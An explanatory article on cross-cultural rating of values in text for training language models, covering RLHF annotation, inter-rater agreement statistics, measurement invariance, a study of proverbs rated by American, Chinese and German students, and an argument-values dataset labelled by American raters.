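# Can raters from one culture judge the values in another culture's text?

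## What raters are asked to do, and what could go wrong across cultures

Developers of language models pay raters to label passages, score them or pick the better of two answers, and use these judgements to train and test models. A rater often belongs to a different culture from the person who wrote the text, or from the people who will read a model's answers. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s over how observers should describe people whose categories they do not share, and raters face the same problem. It is probably worst with values, because writers seldom name the values they rely on.

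Two readers can find different values in the same two-sentence argument: "Mei is the eldest, and her parents are past seventy and live alone. She should give up the job in Toronto and come home." One reader sees duty motivated by conformity, since a daughter does what her parents and neighbours expect. The other sees affection, perhaps with some concern for the family's good name.

A rater who knows that the writer is Chinese still can't tell which reading is right, because filial piety, the Confucian norm for how children treat their parents, covers all of them. *Chinese students' filial piety beliefs and procrastination in mathematics learning* lists loving and supporting parents, maintaining the family's honour and obeying parents' decisions as parts of it. Psychologists now split the norm into a reciprocal form, in which children care for parents out of gratitude, and an authoritarian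 form, in which they suppress their own wishes because parents rank above them. A rater who ticks "conformity" for Mei may be right or wrong depending on which form the writer had in mind. An American rater will recognise the act, since people in Western societies also look after ageing parents, as *Applying the Dual Filial Piety Model in the United States* points out. But that familiarity may mislead a rater who explains the act with a reason from their own culture.

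This also applies outside China. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) uses the example of Aesop's fable about the ant who refuses to feed the grasshopper. One reader learns that hard work pays off, while a more collectivist reader learns that those with resources should share.

### How a judgement reaches a model

Much of this rating work is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the method into four steps. First, raters rank several of a model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several raters judged the same output, developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority rule. Third, they train another model, the reward model, to score new outputs by predicting how much raters would like them. Fourth, they adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model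 scores highly. (Some newer methods train the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, without a reward model.) The reward model scores far more text than any rater sees, so a reading habit that raters share can affect scores well beyond the examples they judged.

Some rating tasks are explicitly about values. Under the rubric in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), an answer passes only if the values ranked highest for the question drive it. A rater can check this only by inferring from the text which values drive the answer.

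### Recognising a value and sharing it

Schwartz (2022), the psychologist whose list of ten basic values much of this research borrows, describes values as beliefs about desirable goals, closely tied to feeling. Values apply across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and are ordered by importance, which guides what a person does when values conflict. Their breadth separates them from attitudes and norms. "Mei should come home" expresses an attitude to one act, and "the eldest looks after the parents" is a norm, while obedience and care for one's family are values.

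Recognising a value in a text is different from endorsing it. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who argues that social media is good because it makes life easier, even if it makes people less polite. To follow this argument, a reader must acknowledge that people find a comfortable life desirable, but to agree with it, the reader must also rank comfort above politeness. The paper's raters only had to recognise values. They imagined asking the arguer "Why is that good?" and decided whether a given value might be the reply. A rater who thinks Mei should stay in Toronto can do this well. RLHF usually calls for endorsement, because it asks raters which answer is better.

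### Accuracy, comparability, entitlement

A rater is accurate if they recover what a text implies to its author or its home readers. Even this standard is imprecise, because home readers differ among themselves. Wu and Piper collected morals for the same stories from readers in 14 languages and measured how close the morals were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs of morals from readers with different languages averaged 0.42. Sharing a language added 0.011, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. An open-ended text may therefore have no single right answer, and an outsider may be accurate if their answer falls within the spread of insiders' answers.

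Scores are comparable if a 4 from one group means the same as a 4 from another. They can fail to be comparable even when every rater understands the text correctly. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), a study of how well generated images meet cultural expectations, some raters gave similar reasons for a judgement but assigned different scores. Raters may also interpret the label differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each might give the same ratings a month later, so a consistency check would not detect the difference. Such cases lack measurement invariance, which requires scores to relate to the thing measured in the same way in every group.

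The question of entitlement is whether these raters may decide how a model treats other people. Coyne distinguishes raters who supply evidence, whose judgements count because of what they say, from raters who have authority because of who they are, such as members of a representative sample of the public. An outsider who has studied Chinese families for thirty years might understand Mei's argument better than most insiders and still have no standing to decide how a chatbot should advise Chinese daughters. A panel drawn fairly from one country's population has some standing in that country, but may misread a text from a neighbouring country.

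In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas, including one titled "Eldest abroad", to three chatbots on behalf of users from ten countries. On a five-point scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria, while for Japan the advice was less individualist than the survey. The study does not trace the gap to raters, and training text or written guidelines could have produced it. But raters could also produce such a gap if they understood Mei's argument correctly and still preferred the answer that tells her to stay.

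### Whose categories

The linguist Kenneth Pike coined the terms emic and etic in 1954 from "phonemic" and "phonetic" (Mostowlansky and Rota, *Emic and etic*, 2020). Phonetics offers one notation for the sounds of all languages, while phonemics describes the contrasts that matter to speakers of a single language. *Audience Culture and Psychological Explanation* (Serpell, 1990) illustrates the difference with the letter p. English speakers treat the breathy p of "pin" and the plain p of "spin" as one sound, but in Chi-Chewa, a language of southern Africa, "pa" with a plain p means "at" and "pha" with a breathy p means "kill".

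An emic description of behaviour uses the distinctions that members of a culture themselves treat as significant. The two-part account of filial piety is a good example. According to *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety*, researchers based it on Chinese history and philosophy, which stressed mutual affection between parent and child before 221 BCE and family hierarchy under the later dynasties.

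An etic description uses categories that a researcher fixes in advance to compare many cultures, such as Schwartz's ten values. Pike treated such categories as a first step toward the emic account, while the anthropologist Marvin Harris thought them the only basis for a science of culture. Pike replied that scholars' etic categories are simply the emic categories of scholars. If so, a list of values reflects how psychologists divide up human motives, and someone still has to show that it fits an argument from Chengdu. A Chinese rater who ticks boxes on an American list is giving an etic description despite being an insider, because the distinction depends on the categories rather than on who uses them.

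When researchers skip that demonstration, they produce what the psychologist John Berry in 1969 called an imposed etic. *Cross-Cultural Psychology as a Scholarly Discipline* (Segall, Lonner and Berry, 1998) applies the term to early studies that used Euro-American theories and tests in other societies and mostly found differences nobody could interpret. A list of values can easily prejudge a case. The taxonomy that Kiesel and colleagues use puts "be honoring elders" under conformity and "be loving" under benevolence, so a rater who sees honouring one's parents as a way of loving them must divide one motive between two headings. Unlike the early studies, though, the taxonomy rests largely on work that psychologists have tested across cultures. As a remedy, Berry proposed a derived etic, a set of common categories that researchers reach only after emic work in several cultures. *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived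 Etics* (Berry, 1989) sets out research steps for developing one.

### What agreement between raters measures

Teams that collect ratings usually check them by asking whether raters agree. Raw agreement flatters the raters, since two people guessing at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes.

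Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 arguments rests on conformity. Both say yes to 40, both say no to 40, and they disagree on 20, with each rater saying yes to ten of those. Their raw agreement, pₒ, is 0.80. Each says yes half the time, so they would agree on half the arguments by chance. Chance agreement, pₑ, is therefore 0.50, and κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The correction for chance is larger when a value is rarer. If both say yes to 5 arguments, both say no to 85, and they split evenly on the other 10, pₒ rises to 0.90, but pₑ rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.44.

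Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to texts at random. In the first example, Dₒ is 0.20 and Dₑ is just over 0.50, so alpha also comes to 0.60. Its advantage is that it handles more than two raters and missing labels, and on a numerical scale it can count 1 against 5 as a worse disagreement than 1 against 2.

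Neither formula takes into account what the author meant. In the earlier example, both raters marked 40 arguments as conformity. If the authors, when asked, said that 30 of those were about gratitude, both raters would be wrong on those 30, but kappa would still be 0.60. The error could be just as large with a kappa of 1.00. People who grew up with the same assumptions about parents and children will tend to make the same mistakes, and kappa counts those shared mistakes as agreement.

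Jeripity Venkata's audit contains a small real example. To compare advice with public opinion, the study matched each dilemma to a survey question, and it matched "Eldest abroad" to one about obedience. GPT-4o matched the ten dilemmas independently, and the two sets of matches agreed with a kappa of 0.62, which the study reports as confirmation. But both sets were limited to the same five topics: authority, gender roles, divorce, obedience and religion. Gratitude and affection were not among the options, so even perfect agreement could not have shown that a home reader would see them in "Eldest abroad".

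Selecting raters can also raise agreement. Coyne reports that when OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. That makes sense if the raters' job is to stand in for the researchers, but it also produces a pool of people who think alike, whether or not they understand an argument from another country. Coyne argues that high agreement is the wrong goal when raters are supposed to represent the range of views in a population.

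### Who judges which texts

The layout of a study decides which of these faults it can detect. Write the average score that raters from culture g give to texts from culture c as

score(g, c) = t(c) + s(g) + d(g, c)

where t is how strongly the texts express the value, s is the group's severity (its constant tendency to score higher or lower than other groups), and d is whatever is peculiar to that group reading those texts, misreading included.

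In a single-pool design, raters from one culture judge texts from all cultures. Their severity cancels out when texts are compared, but a real difference between the texts cannot be distinguished from the raters' trouble with foreign ones. In a nested design, raters from each culture judge only their own culture's texts. Insiders read every text, but differences between the texts cannot be separated from differences in the raters' severity. In a crossed design, raters from each culture judge texts from every culture. Researchers can then separate severity from differences between the texts and detect when groups read a particular culture's texts differently, but they cannot tell which group reads them correctly.

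In an invented example, American raters score Chinese arguments 4 for conformity and American arguments 2, while Chinese raters score them 3 and 2. A single-pool study with American raters would report a gap of two points between the countries' arguments, and a nested study would report one point. Only a crossed study would collect all four scores and show that the two groups disagree only about the Chinese arguments. A difference in severity alone would have shifted the scores for both sets of arguments by the same amount. Finding out whether 3 or 4 is closer to the truth requires first-party labels from the people who wrote the arguments.

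Crossed studies are rare partly because they are expensive and need translation. Wu and Piper machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries into 14 languages and had three readers give a moral for each combination, 588 morals in all. Translation had no significant effect on how similar the readers' morals were. But Wu and Piper economized by using only one novel per country, so their study can't distinguish a difference between Korean and Egyptian stories from a difference between two particular books.

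## Proverbs rated by Americans, Chinese and Germans: a crossed test of measurement invariance

In an early crossed study, *What Folklore Tells Us about Risk and Risk Taking*, Weber, Hsee and Sokolowska (1998) asked raters whether American, Chinese and German proverbs advise people to take risks or avoid them. Earlier experiments had found that people in China made riskier financial choices than Americans, and the researchers wanted to know whether the cause was culture or present economic circumstances. Proverbs accumulate over centuries, so if Chinese proverbs also favoured risk, today's economy could hardly be the whole explanation. They added Germany as a control because its economy is similar to the American one, while its safety net and collectivism are closer to China's.

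### What the raters did and found

Ohio State University's press release *A Bird in The Hand?* (1998) gives the detailed numbers. In the two-country study, 82 American and 87 Chinese college students rated 17 American proverbs, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ...", and 17 Chinese ones, such as "Failure is the mother of success". The researchers translated the proverbs into each group's native language and did not reveal their origins. Students scored each proverb as financial advice and as social advice, from 1 (avoid risk) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (seek risk). They also judged whether it applied to financial and social decisions at all.

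American and Chinese raters both judged the Chinese proverbs more favourable to risk than the American ones, even though the American raters didn't know which sayings were foreign. For one set of proverbs, the American students' scores averaged 2.83 for American sayings and 3.07 for Chinese sayings. These averages are close together on either side of neutral, so neither tradition came out as strongly for or against risk. The two groups of raters agreed on average, but they could still have disagreed about many individual proverbs.

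In the study that included German proverbs, raters placed them between the American and Chinese ones, and closer to the Chinese ones. One would expect this if collectivism mattered more than the economy.

The groups differed in how high they scored the proverbs. Chinese raters gave the proverbs higher scores than American raters did for encouraging financial risk, whichever country the proverbs came from, but the scores for social risk showed no such difference. *Models and mosaics* (Weber and Hsee, 1999) also reports that Chinese raters thought the proverbs encouraged more risk with money than in social matters, while American raters made no such distinction.

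A habit of circling higher numbers can't explain this shift, because it would have raised the social scores too. But the shift matches a difference in the choices people in the two countries make for themselves. In *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions*, Hsee and Weber (1999) had 66 American and 65 Chinese students choose between safe and risky options. On an index from 1 (most cautious) to 4, the Chinese students averaged 2.63 for investments and the Americans 2.26. The groups barely differed when the stakes were an essay grade or relief from a headache.

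Hsee and Weber explain this with the cushion hypothesis. People in a collectivist society can take more financial risk because relatives will help them if they lose money, but relatives can't fix a bad grade. On average, the Chinese students could ask 6.47 people for financial help and the Americans 3.41. Once they took that number into account, nationality was no longer a statistically significant predictor of investment choices.

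So the Chinese raters may have read their own attitude to money into proverbs they only had to interpret. If so, asking raters to recognise a value, but not to endorse it, doesn't fully keep their own values out. But the ratings also fit another explanation, that the shift is part of what the proverbs mean. Someone in Shanghai who tells a brother that failure is the mother of success may really be recommending a bolder investment than someone in Ohio would with the same words.

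### Texts as the thing measured

Psychologists who compare countries by questionnaire have a formal way to describe such shifts. They treat each score as the result of a latent value, meaning a quantity that nobody can observe directly, and write

y = ν + λη + ε

where y is the score, η is the latent value and ε is random error. The intercept, ν, is the score that goes with a latent value of zero, so a higher intercept raises every score by the same amount. The loading, λ, is how much the score changes when the latent value rises by one unit.

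*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the model with attitudes to immigration in Germany and the United States. Respondents say how far they agree that their country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. Each statement has its own intercept and loading. If Germans agree with the statement about support more readily than Americans who have the same attitude, that statement's intercept differs between the countries, and anyone comparing raw scores would mistake this for a difference in attitude.

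The psychometrician William Meredith gave the formal definition of measurement invariance in 1993, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies it to AI systems that take tests designed for people. With g for the group, it is

F(y | η, g) = F(y | η)

Measurement invariance means that people with the same latent value have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. The groups' average scores may still differ, but only because their latent values differ.

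In a survey, the latent value belongs to the person who answers. In the proverb study it belongs to the proverb, and the group of raters takes the place of the questionnaire. For proverb i and rater group g, the equation becomes

y(i, g) = ν(g) + λ(g)η(i) + ε(i, g)

The intercept ν(g) is now the group's severity.

When Germans and Americans answer a survey differently, the difference may come from the people or from the questions, and researchers need several questions to tell which. A crossed design makes part of this problem easier because both groups rate the same proverbs. If each proverb has one latent value for everyone, any systematic difference between the groups' average ratings comes from the raters or the translation. But if a proverb really gives bolder advice in Shanghai, its latent value η differs between the groups, and a difference in meaning appears in the equation as a difference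 between raters.

In *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*, Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014) studied a close parallel, in which mothers, fathers and teachers rated the same children for symptoms of attention deficit and hyperactivity disorder. For hyperactivity, the three kinds of rater had equal loadings and intercepts, so the researchers could compare their averages. Teachers reported less hyperactivity than parents (0.71 against 1.10). For inattention, teachers had lower intercepts, so a child needed more serious symptoms to get the same score from a teacher as from a parent. Geiser and colleagues suggest that teachers see a wider range of inattentive children and judge by a different standard.

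Correlations would not have revealed that only the hyperactivity scores were on a common scale. Teachers' and parents' ratings correlated at 0.42 for hyperactivity and at about 0.45 for inattention. Likewise, an outsider who has read few Chinese arguments may rank them much as insiders do but apply a different standard to all of them.

### Three levels of invariance

Researchers usually test invariance in three steps, each stricter than the one before.

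Configural invariance requires that the same indicators measure the same latent value in every group. It would fail if American raters scored "Failure is the mother of success" for its advice on risk while Chinese raters scored it for its praise of persistence. It would also fail if one group treated financial and social risk as one thing and the other as two. A related difficulty is that a social risk score means little when the rater thinks the proverb has nothing to do with social risk. American students judged that 95% of the American proverbs applied to financial decisions, but only 63% to social ones. For Chinese proverbs, the figures were 78% and 73%.

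Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a one-unit difference between two proverbs produces the same difference in scores from each group. Metric invariance would fail if Americans used the whole scale while Chinese raters stayed close to the middle, even if both groups ranked the proverbs in the same order.

Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, which rules out one group rating more severely than the other. Two groups that meet this condition will, on average, give the same proverb the same score.

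According to Leitgöb and colleagues, researchers can't compare any numbers across groups with configural invariance alone. With metric invariance, they can compare relationships, such as whether age predicts attitudes to immigration equally strongly in two countries. They need scalar invariance to compare averages.

The usual test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers first fit the measurement equation to all groups at once, using the same indicators for each latent value but letting the loadings and intercepts differ between groups. If the model fits well in every group and the standardized loadings are reasonably high (above about 0.3 or 0.4), they accept configural invariance. They then force the loadings to be equal across groups. If the model fits only slightly worse, they accept metric invariance, force the intercepts to be equal as well and check the fit again.

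Researchers once judged the loss of fit with a chi-square test, but simulations showed that the test was often too strict and depended on sample size. Many now use the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 for a model that fits well, and accept a drop of up to about 0.01.

*Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* has a typical result from questionnaires given to Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples. Forcing the loadings to be equal changed the CFI by at most 0.007, but forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered it by between 0.023 and 0.061. The researchers could therefore compare correlations between the two samples, but they advised caution about differences in average scores. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a very small share of comparative studies in the social sciences include such tests before comparing groups, and researchers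 still dispute whether surveys of values pass them.

To test groups of raters in the same way, researchers would treat the proverbs as the cases and ask the raters several questions about each one. Thirty-four proverbs is a small sample for such a model. The main findings of Weber and colleagues concern average ratings, which provide evidence about intercepts but little about loadings.

### A worked example with two groups and two proverbs

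Suppose one proverb is cautious, with a latent value of 2, and another is bold, with a latent value of 4. Group A has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1, so its average scores equal the latent values. The table shows three possibilities for group B, ignoring random error. All the numbers are invented.

| Raters | Intercept | Loading | Cautious proverb | Bold proverb | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
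| Group A | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Group B, full invariance | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Group B, higher intercept | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Group B, weaker loading | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

Group B still finds the right gap between the proverbs despite its higher intercept. The error appears only in comparisons across groups. In a nested study, for example, equally bold proverbs from the two countries would score half a point apart.

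The weaker loading is harder to notice because group B's two scores average 3.0, the same as group A's, so a comparison of averages would suggest that the groups agree. But group B rates the proverbs only half as far apart as group A does. A study that used only group B would report that the two proverbs give fairly similar advice.

However, two proverbs are too few to identify the cause. Group B would also score them 2.5 and 3.5 if its loading were normal but it read the cautious proverb as half a point bolder and the bold one as half a point more cautious, perhaps because one of them was foreign. With 17 proverbs from each country, researchers can tell these explanations apart. A weak loading would bring the scores closer together within both sets, while difficulty with foreign proverbs would shift only the foreign set's scores.

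### When invariance fails for only some questions

Invariance often fails for some questions and holds for others, which psychologists call differential item functioning. The standard check is whether an item measures the same thing at the same difficulty for groups of equal ability, according to *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a study of AI benchmarks in several languages. For example, an arithmetic problem about baseball scores may be harder for children who don't know baseball than for equally able children who do.

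Matching groups on ability can be difficult. For AI benchmarks, equal ability across language versions is ill-defined, according to the 2026 study, because the language itself affects how well models perform. Crossed ratings provide the matching automatically, since both groups judge the same texts. In the proverb study, the financial question functioned differently for Chinese and American raters, but the social question did not. When the shift is in how a group of raters treats certain texts, it is called differential rater functioning. *Rating the Raters* (2026) measures this in language models that score hate speech against different identity groups.

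Researchers can deal with such failures by using partial invariance, letting the intercepts of the problem items differ and relying on the others to keep the scale comparable. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* used this approach to compare how parents and their adolescent children described the same parenting. Full scalar invariance failed, so the researchers had to free the intercepts of some items, including one about telling a child that he or she will one day appreciate the parents' decisions.

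The study follows a rule that at least two items for each latent value should keep equal intercepts. The proverb study's two questions could not meet this rule even if both measured the same latent value, because the financial question's intercept shifted and only the social question's stayed equal.

Approximate methods are useful when there are too many groups for exact equality to be realistic. The alignment method estimates group averages by assuming that most loadings and intercepts are equal across groups and that a few differ. A Bayesian alternative allows small differences in all of them, assuming these are too small to matter. Leitgöb and colleagues present both as ways to compare groups when exact invariance fails. But the assumption behind alignment may be false for raters of foreign texts. If outsiders misread most of a culture's texts in the same direction, alignment has no unaffected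 majority to base the comparison on.

### What cancels when a rater compares two answers

In RLHF, raters usually compare answers instead of scoring each one separately, which changes the effect of these faults. The derivation below is this reference's own reasoning from the measurement equation, not an experimental result, and it doesn't come from the proverb study or the invariance literature.

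Suppose that one rater judges answers A and B and picks the one with the higher score. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

y(A) − y(B) = λ[η(A) − η(B)] + ε(A) − ε(B)

The intercept cancels out when raters choose between answers, because a rater who scores everything half a point too high will make the same choices as one who doesn't. Developers still need a statistical correction for differences in severity if they collect scores on a scale and compare answers that different groups of raters judged.

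Now suppose that the rater also has a shift, δ, that depends on the topic of the text or on where it comes from. The difference becomes

y(A) − y(B) = λ[η(A) − η(B)] + δ(A) − δ(B) + ε(A) − ε(B)

If both answers have the same topic and origin, the two shifts are equal and cancel as well. Otherwise they don't fully cancel and can reverse the rater's choice. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but a shift of this kind is in the same direction every time, so training a reward model on more data from the same raters just increases its confidence in the mistake.

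Topic shifts may not cancel in RLHF, even though raters normally compare two answers to the same question, because the answers may treat the question differently. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a cousin's restaurant. Answer A discusses the restaurant as an investment, and answer B discusses what a refusal would do to the family. The developers want the answer that encourages less risk, and the latent risk values are 3.0 for A and 3.2 for B. Raters without a shift will choose A. Raters who read financial advice as 0.4 points bolder, as the Chinese students did to some unknown degree with proverbs, will score A at 3.4 and B at 3.2, and will choose B.

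A shift by origin could work the same way if one answer used a Chinese saying and the other an American one. An outsider might mark down the unfamiliar saying for reasons unrelated to the advice.

Unequal loadings don't cancel either. When the answers differ in only one value and its loading is positive, a weak loading preserves their order but makes the difference between them look smaller. Reward models commonly use the logistic function to turn a difference in scores into a probability: P(A chosen) = 1/(1 + e^−[s(A) − s(B)]), where s is the model's score for an answer. If the latent values differ by 1, a group with a loading of 1 would choose the answer higher in that value 73% of the time, and a group with a loading of 0.5 would choose it 62% of the time. A reward model trained on the second group would give the value only half as much weight, so other qualities, such as brevity, would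 outweigh it more easily.

With two values, loadings that differ between groups can also reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose answer A scores 3 for candour and 1 for deference to parents, while B scores 1 and 3. Raters who weight candour at 0.8 and deference at 0.4 give A a total of 2.8 and B a total of 2.0. Raters with the opposite weights give A 2.0 and B 2.8. The two groups disagree even though both understood the answers perfectly. When raters are asked which answer is better, the loadings are their own priorities, so forcing the loadings to be equal would remove a real disagreement about values.

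Developers could check for these problems by having raters from both cultures compare the same pairs of answers, including pairs that differ in topic or origin. If the groups differed only in severity, their choices would match apart from random error. If they disagreed mainly on pairs that compare financial advice with family advice, a topic shift would be a likely cause, although the groups could show a similar pattern if they weighted two values differently. Scoring each value separately would help distinguish the two causes.

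### Reading texts and predicting people

In another experiment in the same paper, Hsee and Weber had people judge a foreign culture without any text. They asked 99 students in Chicago and 110 in Shanghai to choose between sure amounts and coin flips, for instance between $400 for certain and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. The Chinese version used the same numbers in yuan. Other questions involved smaller sums, or fines instead of winnings. The students then predicted what people in the United States and in China would choose. An index from 1 (most risk-averse) to 8 (most risk-seeking) summarises the answers. The predictions below are averages over the four conditions.

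| | American students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
| Own choices | 3.41 | 4.23 |
| Predicted by Americans | 4.19 | 3.65 |
| Predicted by Chinese | 5.03 | 4.28 |

American and Chinese students both wrongly predicted that the Chinese would be more risk-averse. Only the Chinese students judged their own group more accurately than the other. They were almost exactly right about other Chinese students but overestimated Americans by 1.62 points. American students overestimated their compatriots by 0.78 points and underestimated the Chinese by 0.58.

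Hsee and Weber considered three explanations and settled on stereotypes, since films and sports coverage in both countries present Americans as adventurous. Another was that people admire risk-taking and so credit their own nation with more of it, but the Chinese students credited Americans with more. The third was that people find foreigners hard to imagine and assume they are close to neutral about risk, but the American students' predictions didn't fit this.

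As further support, they note that the Chinese students thought Americans bolder than the American students did, while the American students thought the Chinese more cautious than the Chinese students did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the American students gave lower predictions for both nationalities, and a difference in severity would produce the same pattern. The American students might also have started from their own choices, which were lower than the Chinese students' choices by a similar amount. But severity can't explain why both groups put the two nationalities in the wrong order, because it cancels out when the same person judges both. The stereotype explains that better.

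The American students who rated proverbs did better at a task that seems no easier. They rated Chinese sayings as more favourable to risk, the opposite of what the stereotype suggests. They read the proverbs without knowing which were Chinese, so they had little occasion to use a stereotype. Raters who knew the origins might have scored the same proverbs differently, but the study had no such group, so we can't tell from it how much hiding the origins helped.

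Reading a culture's texts and guessing about its people are therefore different skills, and rating tasks can conflate them. A rater can use the text to decide what risk an answer encourages, but to decide which answer a Chinese user would prefer, the rater must predict a person's choices, as the students in Chicago did. Good results on the first task are poor evidence that a rater can do the second well.

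The students' predictions were wrong about these lotteries, but other measures of risk-taking give mixed results. In *Differences in Mood, Optimism, and Risk-Taking Behavior*, more Chinese than American students chose a harder version of a puzzle test, which paid more for each correct answer but made failure more likely. In *Culture Modulates the Neural Correlates Underlying Risky Exploration*, participants pumped up a virtual balloon that could burst before they cashed out. Americans averaged 5.55 pumps and Chinese participants 5.44, not a significant difference. A statement such as "Chinese people take more risks" must specify the task before anyone can use it to check a prediction.

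### Limits of the proverb study

The raters in the two-country comparison were college students. Chinese and American students may have more in common than older or less educated people in the two countries do, in which case the comparison would overstate how well outsiders understand foreign sayings. Students may also know fewer proverbs than their grandparents and be less used to hearing them as advice.

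Translation may have helped the outsiders too. A translator has to decide what a saying means, so some of the interpretation was done before the American students saw a Chinese proverb. Translation may also have changed the advice. If the Chinese version of an American proverb sounded bolder than the original, Chinese raters would have given it a higher score even if they read proverbs the same way Americans do. But translation probably doesn't explain the whole financial shift, because the shift appeared for proverbs from both countries and was absent from the social ratings.

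It is also unclear how far a proverb belongs to one country. In an interview with Rollins, *International Faculty Profile Elke Weber*, Weber said that some version of "a bird in the hand" appears in almost every culture, yet the press release gives it as an example of an American proverb. Shared sayings would make the two sets more alike and give outsiders an advantage, since a rater who knows a saying from home doesn't have to interpret a foreign one.

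Raters placed every proverb on a single scale, chosen in advance by the researchers, from avoiding risk to seeking it. They could not answer that a saying was really about patience, shame or loyalty. Because the scale is etic, agreement on it doesn't show that Americans would recover the categories that Chinese speakers themselves use for their proverbs. Advice about risk may also be easier to recognise than the motives behind an argument. "A bird in the hand" states its recommendation almost openly, whereas a reader of the case for Mei's return has to decide whether the motive is gratitude or obedience.

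Finally, a proverb has no author to ask for a first-party label. The Chinese students were the closest available substitute for home readers of the Chinese half of the proverbs, and the American students for the American half. But the Chinese students gave both halves higher financial scores, and we can't tell from either group's scores how much financial risk the proverbs recommend.

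## American raters labelling arguments from Africa, China and India

American and Chinese students rated the same proverbs, so their ratings could be compared. Several datasets that researchers use to teach computers to recognise values don't allow such a comparison. In 2022 Kiesel and colleagues released Webis-ArgValues-22, the first dataset of arguments labelled with the values behind them. It has 5,270 arguments, of which 5,020 come from the United States, 100 from China, 100 from India and 50 from Africa. Raters in the United States labelled all of them.

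### How the raters worked

Each argument has a conclusion, a premise, and a stance for or against the conclusion. The American arguments came from an IBM collection in which paid writers argued both sides of 71 controversial topics. The team asked students from the other regions to recommend authentic sources. It took the African arguments from editorials on African Arguments, a pan-African news site, and the Chinese ones from the question-and-answer site Zhihu. The Indian ones came from Group Discussion Ideas, a blog that lists pros and cons for people preparing for debates.

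The team used the Indian arguments unchanged. The conclusions of the African editorials were mostly implicit, so the team pieced them together from several sentences. They also picked out the main points of longer Zhihu answers and translated them into English. The team had therefore interpreted the African and Chinese texts before any rater saw them.

The raters then applied the "Why is that good?" question to each of 54 values, answering yes or no. The instructions said that one to five values per argument were typical, and explained local terms such as the "996" overtime system (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week), which came up in several Chinese arguments. Raters averaged 2 minutes 40 seconds per argument, or about three seconds per value.

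Kiesel and colleagues recruited the raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 27 of them after a trial. They required raters to be in the United States to ensure their English was good enough, and collected no other personal information. They describe all the raters as having a western background, but they knew only the raters' location, and some may have grown up elsewhere, such as in Nigeria or China.

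At least three raters labelled each argument, and a program called MACE merged their answers into one set. If one rater understood a Chinese argument better than the other two and disagreed with them, the merged set would usually leave out that rater's answer.

Agreement averaged an alpha of 0.49 across the values. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of handling 54 values at once. Readers can infer very little from this figure about agreement on the foreign arguments, because 95% of the arguments were American. The paper reports no separate alpha for each region, and agreement on the Chinese arguments could have been far lower without much effect on the overall figure.

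### What the American labels can't show

Kiesel and colleagues warn that a rater from one culture might misread the values implied in a text from another, and say that finding and reducing such bias requires raters from different cultures. They also say that the arguments from Africa, China and India don't represent those regions and are included to test whether classifiers work on text from unfamiliar sources.

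The paper does report how often each value occurs in each region, and it is easy to forget the warning when reading the numbers. These are some of them:

| Value | Africa | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be honouring elders | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Be respecting traditions | 2% | 0% | 2% | 8.9% |
| Have freedom of thought | 8% | 0% | 4% | 12.4% |
| Have wealth | 6% | 19% | 3% | 10.8% |
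| Have a stable society | 42% | 30% | 17% | 22.8% |

Going by the labels, Americans appeal to tradition and respect for elders more than people in China, India or Africa do. The difference for elders could easily be chance. If Chinese arguments mentioned them at the American rate of 1.2%, a sample of 100 would still have about a 30% chance of containing none.

If the 100 Chinese arguments were independent, a rate of 8.9% would almost never produce zero arguments labelled with tradition by chance. But they support or oppose only 12 conclusions, including that people should protect their privacy online and that the government should crack down on unreasonably high incomes. Someone arguing about high incomes has little reason to bring up tradition, whatever they think of it.

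The American raters may also have missed appeals to tradition in some Chinese arguments. The frequencies depend on what people in a region argue, which arguments the team selected and how the raters read them. Nobody from China, India or Africa relabelled the arguments, so we can't separate these three influences.

One of the Chinese arguments is that fraud gangs use leaked personal information to win people's trust and cheat them. Its merged labels are having privacy, having a stable society and, a little surprisingly, being compliant. We can't tell from the dataset whether a reader in Chengdu would agree that the writer cares about people obeying the law, or would think the worry is about family savings.

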